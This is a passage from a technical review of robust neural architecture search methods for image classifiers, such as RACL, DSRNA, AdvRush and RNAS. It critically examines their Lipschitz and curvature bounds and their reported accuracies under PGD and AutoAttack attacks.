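Nobody can compute λ_F exactly for a deep network, so Dong and colleagues bound it from above in three steps.

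The first step treats the network as a chain of N cells. If one function can at most double a change and the next can at most triple it, the two together multiply it by at most six. The constant of a chain is therefore at most the product of its parts:

$$\lambda_F \le C \prod_{k=1}^{N} \lambda(I_k)$$

Here λ(I_k) is the constant of cell k. C covers the loss function and the final classifier, which the search does not alter.

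The second step looks inside a cell. RACL builds on PC-DARTS, a cheaper variant of DARTS that has a weight β for each connection as well as a weight α for each operation. The change in a sum is at most the sum of the changes, so node j multiplies a change in its inputs by at most

$$s_j = \sum_{i<j} \beta^{(i,j)} \sum_{o \in O} \alpha_o^{(i,j)} \lambda_o$$

where λ_o is the constant of operation o. The third step multiplies these factors over all nodes and cells:

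$$\lambda_F \le C \prod_{k=1}^{N} \prod_{j} s_{k,j}$$

What remains is a constant for each operation:

- "zero" gets 0;
- the identity and max pooling get 1;
- average pooling gets 1/√S, where S is the stride, the distance the pooling window moves each time;
- a convolution gets its spectral norm, which is the most that its weight matrix can stretch any vector.

RACL estimates the spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the matrix to a vector until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most.

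If an edge gives weight 0.5 to a convolution with spectral norm 2.4, 0.3 to the identity and 0.2 to max pooling, its Lipschitz constant is at most 0.5 × 2.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.7. Moving 0.3 of the weight from the convolution to the identity lowers this bound to 1.28. Minimising the bound therefore favours operations without parameters over any convolution whose norm is above 1, and a cell with no connections at all would have the smallest bound. RobNet's findings instead favour dense cells with many convolutions. In RACL, only the clean loss stops the search from removing all the connections.

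RACL's supernet has 8 cells with 4 intermediate nodes each, so the product has 32 factors. If each factor is 1.5, the product is about 430,000, but if each is 1.1, it is only about 21. Because small reductions at each node compound, Dong and colleagues focus on the design of the cell.

### Does the derivation hold?

The bound above has several problems, some of which matter more than others.

The product over nodes treats a cell's nodes as a chain, but some of them work in parallel. Let K_j be the Lipschitz constant from the cell's input to node j. The correct upper bound on K_j is the sum of β^(i,j) λ^(i,j) K_i over the earlier nodes i, where λ^(i,j) is the Lipschitz constant of the edge from i to j. If every factor s_j is at least 1, the product is still a valid upper bound on each K_j, though often a very loose one.

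The cell's output, however, concatenates all four nodes. If each node copies the cell's input, every factor is 1 and so is the product, but the output contains four copies of any change to the input, which doubles the change's ℓ2 norm. Over eight cells, the product therefore omits a factor of 2⁸ = 256. This is fairly harmless because the correction is the same for every architecture and C could absorb it.

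Factors below 1 are a more serious problem. If node 1 of a cell has a factor of 0.001 and the other three nodes form a chain that bypasses it, with a factor of 10 each, the product is 1, yet the chain multiplies a change by 1,000. At the extreme, a single node with only "zero" operations makes the product 0 for the whole network, although every other node's output still depends on the image. Counting each factor below 1 as 1 and doubling the result for each cell would restore a valid bound, but RACL does neither.

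The search could easily reach such factors, because the equations, unlike the softmax in DARTS, don't make the α on an edge add up to one. Multiplying every α by 0.9 would divide the product by about 29 but leave the final architecture unchanged, since RACL keeps the operation with the largest αβ on each edge. The constraint affects the choice of architecture only by lowering α more for some operations than for others, which it does because its gradient is largest for the operations that contribute most to the bound.

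The constant for max pooling is also wrong in the ℓ2 norm. The search uses overlapping 3×3 windows, and at stride 1 a single pixel can be the maximum of nine of them. Raising that pixel by 1 then raises nine outputs by 1, which is a change of √9 = 3 in the ℓ2 norm.

RACL's experiments use ℓ∞ attacks, but its constants for convolutions are for the ℓ2 norm. Constraints in ℓ2 can help against ℓ∞ attacks too, as Dong and colleagues note from earlier work, but converting between the norms makes the bound much looser. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Even with 1.1 per node and C = 1, the upper bound on the increase in loss is then about 37. A network that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of only 2.3, so a bound this large gives no useful guarantee of robustness.

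Most importantly, RACL's bound applies to the supernet. The final network uses the selected operations without scaling them by architecture weights, and its own weights are trained from scratch and have different spectral norms, so the bound does not carry over. RACL's constraint is therefore best seen as a heuristic for choosing operations, and only experiments can show whether it works.

### Why RACL draws architecture parameters from distributions

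DARTS learns a single number for each architecture parameter. Dong and colleagues argued that some of these numbers are more reliable than others. RACL therefore learns a distribution for each α and β, with a mean and a spread, where a wide spread means low confidence. It draws the parameter from this distribution during the search.

The distributions are log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the parameter follows the normal bell curve. One reason is that such a variable is always positive, as a Lipschitz bound requires. The other is that the bound consists of sums and products. A product of independent log-normal variables is also log-normal, because multiplying numbers adds their logarithms. A sum is not, but a log-normal variable with the same mean and variance can stand in for it. If ln α_o has mean μ_o and standard deviation σ_o, the constant of an edge has mean M and variance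 V:

$$M = \sum_o \lambda_o\, e^{\mu_o + \sigma_o^2/2}, \qquad V = \sum_o \lambda_o^2\, e^{2\mu_o + \sigma_o^2}\left(e^{\sigma_o^2} - 1\right)$$

The log-normal variable that matches them has

$$\sigma_{\text{edge}}^2 = \ln\left(1 + \frac{V}{M^2}\right), \qquad \mu_{\text{edge}} = \ln M - \frac{\sigma_{\text{edge}}^2}{2}$$

The same calculation, with β in place of α, combines the means and variances of the edges into a mean and variance for each node. The logarithm of the whole bound then has mean μ, the sum of the node means plus ln C, and variance σ², the sum of the node variances.

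RACL can then require the bound to stay below the target with probability at least η, which it calls the confidence:

$$\Pr[\lambda_F \le \lambda^*] \ge \eta \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \ln \lambda^* - \mu \ge \Phi^{-1}(\eta)\,\sigma$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, about 1.28 for η = 0.9. If an operation's weight is uncertain, σ is larger, so μ must fall. The search can lower μ by shrinking the weights of uncertain operations, which are then unlikely to be included in the final cell.

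Dong and colleagues replaced σ with σ² to make the constraint convex and easier to optimize, so η no longer gives the confidence that the bound stays below the target. In the earlier example of 32 factors, each with a typical value of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in its logarithm, the bound has a median of 21 and a σ of 0.57. The target must be at least 44 for the bound to stay below it with 90% probability. With σ² in place of σ, a target of 32 satisfies the constraint, but the bound stays below 32 only 77% of the time.

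Adding up the variances also assumes that the cells vary independently. In DARTS, the six normal cells share one set of architecture parameters, and the two reduction cells share another. If all cells of a type use the same draw, the true variance in this example is five times as large. η sets how strongly to penalize uncertainty, and its value shouldn't be read as a real probability.

RACL solves the problem with a method called ADMM. It writes the violation of the constraint as c = μ + Φ⁻¹(η)σ² − ln λ* and optimizes

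$$\min_{\mu,\sigma}\; \max_{\theta}\; L + \theta c + \frac{\rho}{2} c^2$$

where L is the loss, θ is an adjustable price on the violation and ρ is a fixed number. With the network's weights held fixed, each round updates the means, then the spreads, and then raises θ by ρc. The price keeps growing for as long as the bound exceeds its target. As written, the formula also penalizes a bound that is below the target, so it pulls the bound towards λ* from both sides.

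### RACL's results

Dong and colleagues searched on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs and adversarially trained the resulting network with PGD-7 at 8/255. The comparison includes NASNet and AmoebaNet, two early architectures found by reinforcement learning and evolution, respectively. None of the first four networks in the table was found by searching for robustness.

| Network | Millions of parameters | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-20 |
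|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet | 3.2 | 83.41% | 56.40% | 45.59% | 39.47% |
| NASNet | 3.8 | 83.66% | 55.67% | 51.72% | 48.02% |
| DARTS | 3.3 | 83.75% | 55.75% | 49.53% | 44.91% |
| PC-DARTS | 3.6 | 83.94% | 52.67% | 47.36% | 41.92% |
| RobNet-medium | 5.7 | 78.33% | 54.55% | – | 49.13% |
| RACL | 3.6 | 83.89% | 57.44% | 53.29% | 49.34% |

The most informative comparison is with PC-DARTS, the search that RACL modifies. The two networks have the same size and almost the same clean accuracy, but RACL is 7.4 points more robust under PGD-20. However, PC-DARTS happened to be a weak starting point. NASNet comes within 1.3 points of RACL, and robustness varies by 8.5 points among the four architectures from ordinary searches.

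RACL leads RobNet-medium by only 0.21 points under PGD-20 and 0.08 under PGD-100, though it has much higher clean accuracy and fewer parameters. The RobNet figures are identical to those Guo and colleagues published, so the two networks were presumably trained separately in different laboratories, and differences this small don't show that RACL is more robust.

The comparison also leaves out RobNet-free, which scored 52.74% in its own paper, 3.4 points more than RACL. Dong and colleagues say they chose the RobNets closest to RACL in size. RobNet-free is slightly smaller than RobNet-medium, so size can't be the reason for leaving it out.

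The two PGD columns also look odd. These networks lose between 3.7 and 6.1 points when the attack goes from 10 to 20 steps, whereas RobNet-free loses only 0.06 points in a table published by another group. The step size may explain the difference. For networks with standard training, Dong and colleagues describe a 10-step attack with steps of ε/10, which can barely move a pixel from its original value to the limit. If they used it here too, the PGD-10 figures come from a much weaker attack.

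That affects the ablation study, which reports only PGD-10:

| Setting | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound without distributions | 84.09% | 55.50% | 48.12% |
| η = 0.9, ρ = 0.0001 | 85.24% | 55.54% | 45.54% |
| η = 0.9, ρ = 0.001 | 83.89% | 57.44% | 53.29% |
| η = 0.9, ρ = 0.01 | 78.71% | 53.40% | 51.23% |
| η = 0.7, ρ = 0.001 | 82.15% | 55.60% | 51.17% |

The first row uses the Lipschitz bound with ordinary architecture parameters and beats PC-DARTS by only 0.8 points. Adding the distributions brought another 5.2 points. The gain appears to require both the bound and the random sampling. Sampling might have helped for reasons unrelated to Lipschitz constants, such as making the search explore more, but the second row, which keeps the sampling and makes the constraint very weak, has the lowest score under PGD-10.

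However, each row is a single figure, and differentiable searches can return quite different cells from different random starting points. Dong and colleagues used the best of the five settings for their main results. Because the results for those settings differ by up to nearly eight points, some of RACL's advantage could be luck.

The RACL architecture gives a network little protection without adversarial training. After standard training, RACL had 97.44% clean accuracy but only 1.93% robust accuracy under PGD-10. PC-DARTS had 0.18% robust accuracy, and both robust accuracies are too low to be useful in practice.

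### DSRNA's two measures of robustness

Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2021) also added robustness to a differentiable search in *DSRNA*, but they measured it on particular images. A Lipschitz constant describes the worst case over all possible inputs, most of which look nothing like a photograph, so a measure that applies only near real images can be much tighter.

DSRNA keeps the two-level problem of DARTS and subtracts a robustness measure R from the validation loss:

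$$\min_\alpha \; \left( L_{\text{val}} - \gamma R_{\text{val}} \right)$$

Both terms are sums over the validation images, the weights come from standard training as in DARTS, and γ is 0.01. The search trades accuracy against robustness at a fixed rate, whereas RACL has a target to meet.

The first choice for R comes from robustness certificates. A certificate for an image is a distance within which no attack, however clever, can change the prediction. Finding the largest such distance is infeasible, so DSRNA computes a lower bound on it by enclosing each operation between two linear functions of its input:

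$$A_L * \Phi^{\text{in}} + B_L \;\le\; \Phi^{\text{out}} \;\le\; A_U * \Phi^{\text{in}} + B_U$$

Convolutions are linear, and so is batch normalization (which rescales a layer's values) once its statistics are fixed. The gap between the upper and lower linear bounds therefore comes from the non-linear operations. ReLU, for example, replaces negative values with zero. If its input z lies between −1 and 1, its output lies between the lines z/2 and (z + 1)/2, which are half a unit apart.

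DSRNA multiplies each operation's bounds by its architecture parameter and combines them from node to node to get bounds for the entire network. The result is a differentiable function of the architecture parameters α, so gradient descent can increase it. The bounds get looser with every layer, and the gradients are slow to compute. This version of the search, DSRNA-CB, took ten times as long as the version that uses a measure that is faster to compute.

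The cheaper measure uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each pixel value. Let J_k(x) be its row for output k. For a small attack δ of size at most ε in the p-norm,

$$|f_k(x+\delta) - f_k(x)| \approx |J_k(x)^\top \delta| \le \|J_k(x)\|_q\, \varepsilon, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

This is Hölder's inequality. For an ℓ∞ attack, q is 1, and the norm is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. If an image has three pixel values and the derivatives are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, the sum is 0.8, so an attack of 8/255 can move the output by about 0.025. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same calculation to explain adversarial examples in a linear unit. DSRNA averages these norms over outputs and images and makes the average small.

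This measure applies directly to ℓ∞ attacks, without the conversion from ℓ2 that RACL needs. Hosseini and colleagues call it the Jacobian norm bound, but it isn't strictly a bound because the first step is an approximation. A network's output can be insensitive to tiny changes at the original image but much more sensitive a short distance away, still within the range the attacker is allowed.

DSRNA's Jacobian measure and RACL's constant also depend on the scale of the outputs. Dividing all of a network's output scores by ten makes both ten times smaller without changing how any image is classified, so every adversarial example still works. The loss term discourages this, since shrinking the scores makes correct predictions less confident.

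The methods of Hosseini and colleagues do not guarantee a robust final network, although their paper calls them "guaranteed to obtain robust architectures" because they optimize robustness explicitly. As with RACL, the guarantee fails because a certificate applies only to one network with one set of weights. The search used a small network of 8 cells, and the final network has 20 cells and new weights.

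### DSRNA's experiments

The published robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 are high under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. The PC-DARTS-ADV search applies adversarial perturbations to the architecture parameters themselves.

| Network | Final training | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-free | adversarial training | 52.74% | 50.13% |
| PC-DARTS-ADV | Jacobian regularization | 57.11% | 55.29% |
| DSRNA-Jacobian | Jacobian regularization | 59.77% | 59.11% |
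| DSRNA-CB | Jacobian regularization | 60.22% | 59.24% |
| DSRNA-Combined | Jacobian regularization | 61.06% | 59.83% |

As the second column shows, the weights of the DSRNA networks were trained with Jacobian regularization, a penalty on large derivatives, while the RobNets had adversarial training. This undermines the comparison with RobNet, because the difference of 7 to 8 points under PGD-20 combines the effects of architecture and training method.

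Some of the other comparisons are worse. Hosseini and colleagues used an attack size of 2/255 for FGSM on CIFAR-10 and for all PGD attacks on ImageNet. The RobNet scores they list for comparison exactly match those Guo and colleagues had published for attacks of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, so RobNet appears to have been tested against attacks two to four times as large.

The comparison with PC-DARTS-ADV is fairer, because both had the same kind of final training and the figures are averages of five runs. DSRNA-CB leads by 3.1 points under PGD-20, with standard deviations of only about 0.1. This is decent evidence that the certified bound can improve a search, at least for networks trained with Jacobian regularization. But DSRNA-CB did not lead in every test. On ImageNet, PC-DARTS-ADV did better under PGD-100 (46.59% against 45.39%) and worse under AutoAttack (41.79% against 44.05%).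 On MNIST (handwritten digits), the two were level under PGD-100.

The certificates are small. The average ℓ∞ lower bound on CIFAR-10 was 0.0049 for DSRNA-CB, 0.0040 for PC-DARTS-ADV and 0.0024 for RobNet-large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.0049 corresponds to 1.2 of the 255 levels, compared with 8 for the attacks. The ranking may again be partly due to Jacobian regularization, which directly reduces the sensitivity that a certificate measures.

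The clean accuracies are hard to believe alongside these results. Hosseini and colleagues report 97.4% to 97.5%, which is what the same kind of network gets from standard training. If a network with 3.5 million parameters also had nearly 60% accuracy under AutoAttack, it would have removed most of the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Even the most robust model on RobustBench in 2026 had a clean accuracy of 93.6%.

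### Results after identical adversarial training

*Robust Network Architecture Search via Feature Distortion Restraining* (Qian, Huang and colleagues) and *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (Ou, Feng and Sun, 2024) later compared RACL and DSRNA with other searched networks after PGD-7 adversarial training. P-DARTS is another variant of DARTS that is not designed for robustness.

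| Network | PGD-20, Qian and colleagues | AutoAttack, Qian and colleagues | PGD-20, Ou and colleagues | AutoAttack, Ou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 44.91% | 39.98% | 50.45% | 46.79% |
| P-DARTS | 42.72% | 37.22% | 51.32% | 48.52% |
| RobNet-free | 51.68% | 48.06% | 52.09% | 48.56% |
| RACL | 50.02% | 47.64% | 52.13% | 48.59% |
| DSRNA | 51.34% | 48.85% | 49.11% | 44.87% |

DSRNA loses most of its reported advantage in the comparisons by Ou and colleagues and by Qian and colleagues. In both papers, its clean accuracy after adversarial training is about 81%, the lowest of the five, and its AutoAttack score is 10 to 15 points below the originally published score. The papers disagree about whether DSRNA is better or worse than RACL. One reason may be size, since Ou and colleagues list 2.0 million parameters for DSRNA and Qian and colleagues list 3.5 million.

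RACL performs about as well as RobNet-free, the best RobNet, with about a third fewer parameters (3.6 million against 5.6 million). Under AutoAttack, its accuracy is 0.03 points higher in one table and 0.42 points lower in the other. This is a respectable result, though much weaker than the original paper suggested.

The tables differ most on searches without a robustness objective. Under AutoAttack, P-DARTS is 10.4 points behind RACL in Qian and colleagues' table and 0.07 points behind in Ou and colleagues' table. The second table deserves more weight. In the first, the clean, FGSM and PGD-20 scores of DARTS and PC-DARTS match those in the RACL paper to two decimal places, so they were probably copied from it. DARTS also scores slightly higher in that table under PGD-100 than under PGD-20, which makes sense only if the two scores come from different training runs.

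If P-DARTS is as robust as RACL after good adversarial training of both, RACL's Lipschitz constraint added little. In the second table, RACL leads DARTS by 1.8 points under AutoAttack. That is more than the variation of 0.3 to 0.7 points that Ning and colleagues found between training runs, but much less than the 7.4 points by which RACL beat PC-DARTS in the RACL paper.

### Later searches that limit movement inside the network

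Qian and colleagues also used a limit but measured movement with actual attacks. Their search, RNAS, feeds the supernet a clean image and its adversarial version, then compares the distributions of values in each output channel of each cell using KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The average over channels and cells is the "network vulnerability", which must not exceed a limit H. This measure resembles RobNet's FSP distance, but RNAS applies it throughout the search, while RobNet used FSP distance only to reject finished candidates.

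In each epoch of the search, RNAS first updates the weights and architecture parameters on adversarial examples without enforcing the limit, then moves the architecture parameters to the nearest point that satisfies it. With H = 0.00001, the resulting network reached 54.85% accuracy under PGD-20 and 52.34% under AutoAttack, compared with 51.68% and 48.06% for RobNet-free in the same table.

Because RNAS also minimizes the adversarial loss, its lead alone doesn't show that the limit helps. Varying H is a better test. As H fell, robust accuracy gradually rose on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 and SVHN the same architectures improved at first and then got rapidly worse. Qian and colleagues conclude that a very strict limit fits the architecture too closely to the dataset used in the search. RACL and DSRNA could have the same problem.

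Another line of work tries to remove the dependence on weights that breaks the guarantees of RACL and DSRNA. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) derives an expression for the Lipschitz constant from the architecture instead of from trained parameters. It analyzes architectures but does not search for them. Such an expression can capture only part of what determines the constant, because training alone can change it greatly, as in the two networks with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8.

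Ou, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures*, reject this approach and argue that a search should minimize the loss on adversarial examples directly. They classify the Lipschitz constant, the certified bound and the Jacobian norm as "indirect metrics" because none of them measures whether the network still predicts correctly after an attack. RACL, for example, uses the Lipschitz constant as a proxy for robustness and estimates it from spectral norms, which are themselves approximated with a few rounds of power iteration. The adversarial loss is also an estimate, since it depends on the attack and on the supernet's shared weights, but it is much closer to what the final test measures.

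## Searching for a smooth loss or a low adversarial loss

RACL and DSRNA try to limit how steeply a network's output or loss can change. AdvRush (Mok et al.) penalizes the curvature of the loss, because a loss that is flat at an image can still rise sharply nearby. Most later methods instead generate adversarial examples during the search and measure either the loss on them or how much they change the network's internal values.

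### Curvature and the worst-case loss

Around an image x, the loss after a small change δ is approximately

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. H is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that gradient changes as the pixels change. Each eigenvalue of H is the curvature of the loss along the corresponding eigenvector. The largest, λ_max, is the curvature along v, the direction in which the loss curves upwards most sharply.

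Suppose the attacker's change has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε. The gradient term is largest when δ points along g, and the curvature term is largest when δ points along v. If g and v line up, a single change achieves both:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\|g\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 \lambda_{\max}$$

Suppose two networks have the same clean loss and a gradient of length 1, but λ_max is 2 in one and 20 in the other. A change of length 0.3 raises the loss by 0.3 + 0.09 = 0.39 in the flatter network and by 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 in the more curved one.

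Mok and colleagues rest their method on a theorem from earlier work. It concerns networks with the same architecture whose weights lie on a curve between the standard-trained weights and the adversarially trained ones. Along that curve, the worst-case loss rises and falls with λ_max, provided that:

- the clean loss is the same everywhere on the curve;
- the quadratic approximation above is accurate;
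- g and v line up, so that c = |gᵀv|/‖g‖ is close to 1.

The clean loss is almost certainly not constant in practice. AdvRush's network had 97.58% clean accuracy after standard training and 87.30% after adversarial training. The quadratic approximation is reasonable for tiny changes, but it is not guaranteed to hold for an attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255, which is a large change in the ℓ2 norm.

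The alignment of g and v is more plausible. Suppose a network has only two classes, and s is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. If s is linear near the image and p is the probability the network gives the correct class, then

$$g = -(1-p)\nabla s, \qquad H = p(1-p)\,\nabla s\,\nabla s^\top$$

Both g and v point along ∇s, so c is exactly 1. With ten classes, g and v align only approximately, and the alignment should be best when only one incorrect class is a plausible alternative to the correct one.

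The same formula shows why curvature is a flawed measure of robustness. In the two-class case, λ_max is p(1 − p)‖∇s‖². The factor p(1 − p) is 0.09 when p = 0.9 but only about 0.001 when p = 0.999. A very confident network can therefore have an almost flat loss at the image itself even when an adversarial example is close by. PGD fails on overconfident networks for the same reason.

A bigger problem is that the theorem compares different weights for one architecture. AdvRush has to compare different architectures, all with standard-trained weights, and predict how robust they will be after adversarial training. The theorem doesn't cover that, so it motivates the method but doesn't justify it.

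### The AdvRush regularizer

AdvRush keeps the two-level problem of DARTS and adds a penalty to the loss that the architecture parameters minimize:

$$\min_\alpha \; L_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) + \gamma L_\lambda$$

Ideally, L_λ would be the Frobenius norm of H, the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. This is never smaller than λ_max, so reducing it limits the largest eigenvalue. But for a CIFAR-10 image, H has over nine million entries (3,072 × 3,072), too many to compute at every step.

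Mok and colleagues therefore measure how much the gradient changes over a short distance. If l(x) is the gradient of the loss at x, z is a direction and h is a step size, then

$$Hz \approx \frac{l(x+hz) - l(x)}{h}$$

Averaging over many random directions would give an estimate of the whole norm, but each direction costs another gradient calculation. AdvRush uses just one direction, in which earlier work had found high curvature:

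$$L_\lambda = \| l(x + hz^*) - l(x) \|, \qquad z^* = \frac{\text{sign}(g)}{\|\text{sign}(g)\|}$$

(The division by h disappears into γ.)

The direction z* is the one FGSM uses. With h = 1.5, the value in AdvRush, each pixel value moves by 1.5/√3072 ≈ 0.027. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 7/255, nearly as large as the usual attack. AdvRush thus compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a point very close to an FGSM example. The difference between them is a poor estimate of the Hessian at the clean image, but probably a better guide to robustness, because it covers the distance an attacker can use. The large step also makes AdvRush more like searches with adversarial examples than its theory suggests. But its penalty depends on how much the gradient changes, whereas those searches usually measure whether the classification is still correct.

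The search lasts 60 epochs. The first 50 are ordinary DARTS on clean images, since the shape of the loss is not informative while the supernet is untrained. The last ten add the penalty with γ = 0.01. The penalty is used to update only the architecture parameters, and the supernet's weights minimize the clean loss throughout. The usual DARTS rule then picks the final cell.

### How much AdvRush gains

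The AdvRush network has 4.2 million parameters. After PGD-7 adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it reached 87.30% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy was 53.07% under PGD-20 and 50.04% under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Mok and colleagues trained six other networks the same way, and AdvRush had higher clean and robust accuracy than all of them.

In their introduction, they report a lead of 3.04 points over RobNet-free under AutoAttack, but their results table lists RobNet-free at 48.56%, which makes the lead only 1.5 points. P-DARTS, which has no robustness objective, is at 48.52%.

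Other groups got smaller leads when they trained the AdvRush architecture themselves. Ou and colleagues measured 49.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.7 points above the RobNet-free figure in their table. Qian and colleagues measured 48.29%, 0.2 points above RobNet-free. Clean accuracy was also lower than first reported, at 85.59% in one retest and 84.57% in the other.

The regularizer's own contribution is also modest. DARTS run for the same 60 epochs without it produced a network with 84.01% clean accuracy and 52.03% under PGD-20, so the penalty added about one point of robust accuracy and three of clean accuracy. Varying γ gives a similar picture:

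| γ | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 85.65% | 52.70% | 52.39% |
| 0.005 | 85.68% | 52.93% | 52.61% |
| 0.01 | 87.30% | 53.07% | 52.80% |
| 0.02 | 83.15% | 53.42% | 53.19% |
| 0.1 | 83.03% | 53.67% | 52.20% |

Robust accuracy under PGD-20 rises with every increase in γ, which suggests that the penalty has an effect. But a hundredfold increase in γ adds only one point, and under PGD-100 the strongest penalty gives the lowest accuracy. Each row comes from a single search, and the differences are not much larger than the variation Ning and colleagues found between training runs.

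Mok and colleagues found some direct evidence that the AdvRush architecture is smoother. They plotted the loss around an image for AdvRush and P-DARTS, and the AdvRush surface was visibly flatter after both standard and adversarial training. The effect of the search therefore seems to persist after a single cell is selected and trained from scratch, although they judged the flatness by eye. AdvRush also had the highest accuracy against adversarial examples made on each of the other six networks.

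The architecture transferred well to CIFAR-100, where it scored 30.15% under PGD-20, compared with 28.67% for DenseNet-121 and 25.83% for P-DARTS. On Tiny-ImageNet it was less than a point ahead of P-DARTS. On SVHN it reached 91.14%, and Mok and colleagues suggested that a robust architecture may be enough on easy datasets, without advanced training methods. The retest by Qian and colleagues casts doubt on this. In their experiments, AdvRush had 89.89% accuracy on SVHN under PGD-20 but only 75.52% under AutoAttack, so PGD greatly overstates robustness on that dataset. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks differed by only four points.

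A lead of about a point also raises the question of how well a randomly chosen cell would do. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* released data on many adversarially trained networks from one small search space, and these data can be used to test this for AdvRush.

### Using the adversarial loss itself

Instead of penalizing curvature, a search can train the architecture parameters on adversarial examples. Mok and colleagues tried this with FGSM and PGD-7, with and without warm-up epochs. The six resulting networks scored between 46.2% and 48.8% under PGD-20, worse than DARTS with no robustness objective. They conjectured that the search fails when the weights fit clean images while the architecture parameters fit attacked ones. This can't be the full explanation, because training the weights on adversarial examples as well gave only 46.87%.

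Other groups have had much better results with adversarial examples. The table gives published figures at 8/255 after PGD-7 adversarial training. Two unrelated methods are called RNAS. The 2022 RNAS is the feature-distortion search by Qian and colleagues, and the 2023 RNAS is from *Robust Neural Architecture Search* by Zhu, Li and colleagues. ARNAS is the 2024 method by Ou and colleagues.

| Architecture | Millions of parameters | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
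|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRush | 4.2 | 87.30% | 60.87% | 53.07% | 50.05% |
| RNAS-H (2022) | 3.5 | 84.13% | 61.90% | 53.48% | 50.54% |
| RNAS-L (2022) | 3.2 | 85.16% | 62.61% | 54.85% | 52.34% |
| RNAS-max (2023) | 3.4 | 86.30% | 59.59% | 52.65% | – |
| RNAS-uniform (2023) | 3.4 | 85.42% | 55.36% | 47.52% | – |
| ARNAS (2024) | 4.5 | 85.92% | 62.45% | 55.87% | 52.66% |

Qian and colleagues trained their final networks for 600 epochs, while Ou and colleagues trained theirs for 200, so the 0.3-point gap between ARNAS and RNAS-L under AutoAttack is not evidence that either architecture is more robust.

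### RNAS (2022): limiting feature distortion

The idea behind the 2022 RNAS came from an experiment on two ordinary networks, VGG16 and ResNet-18. Qian and colleagues found that the difference between a layer's values on clean and attacked images grew by orders of magnitude from the early layers to the late ones. It was much smaller in adversarially trained networks. Their search therefore limits this distortion while minimizing both the clean and the adversarial loss:

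$$\min_\alpha \; L_{\text{val}} + L_{\text{val}}^{\text{adv}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(\alpha) \le H$$

where F is the average distortion over all cells, H is here the limit rather than the Hessian, and the weights minimize the adversarial training loss. For the first 15 epochs the search trains only the weights. After that, it alternates between updates that ignore the limit and a step that brings α back within it.

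RNAS-H uses a limit of 0.0001 and RNAS-L a stricter one of 0.00001. On CIFAR-10, the stricter limit raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.8 points, with a slightly smaller network.

An experiment on Tiny-ImageNet supports their view that a strict limit ties the architecture to the dataset used in the search. When they transferred the CIFAR-10 cells, RNAS-L, which has the strict limit, scored 23.02% under AutoAttack and RNAS-H scored 24.22%. When they repeated the search on Tiny-ImageNet, RNAS-L rose to 25.74% and RNAS-H only to 24.82%.

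Qian and colleagues also ran the C&W attack on CIFAR-10, which directly reduces the margin between the correct class and its closest rival. AutoAttack is normally the stronger test, but RNAS-L scored 45.57% under C&W, almost seven points lower than under AutoAttack, and most other networks in the table also did worse under C&W. If the C&W attack stayed within 8/255, the true robust accuracy of RNAS-L is at most 45.57%, and RNAS-H, with 50.74% under C&W, is the better network. More likely, the C&W attack made larger changes than the others, although the paper describes all its attacks as having an ℓ∞ limit.

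### RNAS (2023): adversarial examples or random noise

The 2023 RNAS compares the network's final output on a clean image x with its output on a changed version x′. With m as the supernet and S as the set of permitted changes, the architecture parameters minimize

$$L_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) + \lambda \max_{x' \in S} f(m(x'), m(x))$$

and the weights minimize the same expression on the training set, with λ = 1. Zhu and colleagues call f a similarity, but the formula makes sense only if f measures how different the outputs are, since the attack maximizes f and the search then minimizes it. TRADES uses the same kind of penalty to train weights.

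The RNAS-max version finds x′ with ten PGD steps. RNAS-uniform replaces the attack with random noise of up to about 8/255, which cuts the search from 4.3 GPU days to 0.5. RNAS-uniform scored 47.52% under PGD-20, about three points below the published DARTS cell, so it did not bear out Zhu and colleagues' hope that architectures insensitive to noise would also resist attacks.

Goodfellow and colleagues' analysis of a linear unit shows why random noise is a weak substitute for an attack. With n inputs and weights of average size m, a worst-case attack that shifts each input by ε changes the output by εmn. Shifts of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, so they typically change the output by only about εm√n. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the random change is about 55 times smaller. Training a supernet on noise therefore provides very little information about how its candidates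 will behave under attack.

The case for RNAS-max is also weaker than it looks. Its 52.65% under PGD-20 is the best score in the paper's comparison, but that comparison leaves out AdvRush, which had 53.07%. The figures for the other networks are identical to those of Mok and colleagues, so the omission is hard to explain. (The survey by Gambella and colleagues describes this RNAS as a search with noisy samples, but the results it lists are those of RNAS-max.)

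Zhu and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which can reduce accuracy far more than other attacks do. In the ARNAS paper's comparison, ABanditNAS-10, another network found by architecture search, has 81.31% accuracy under FGSM and 50.51% under PGD-20, but 16.03% under AutoAttack.

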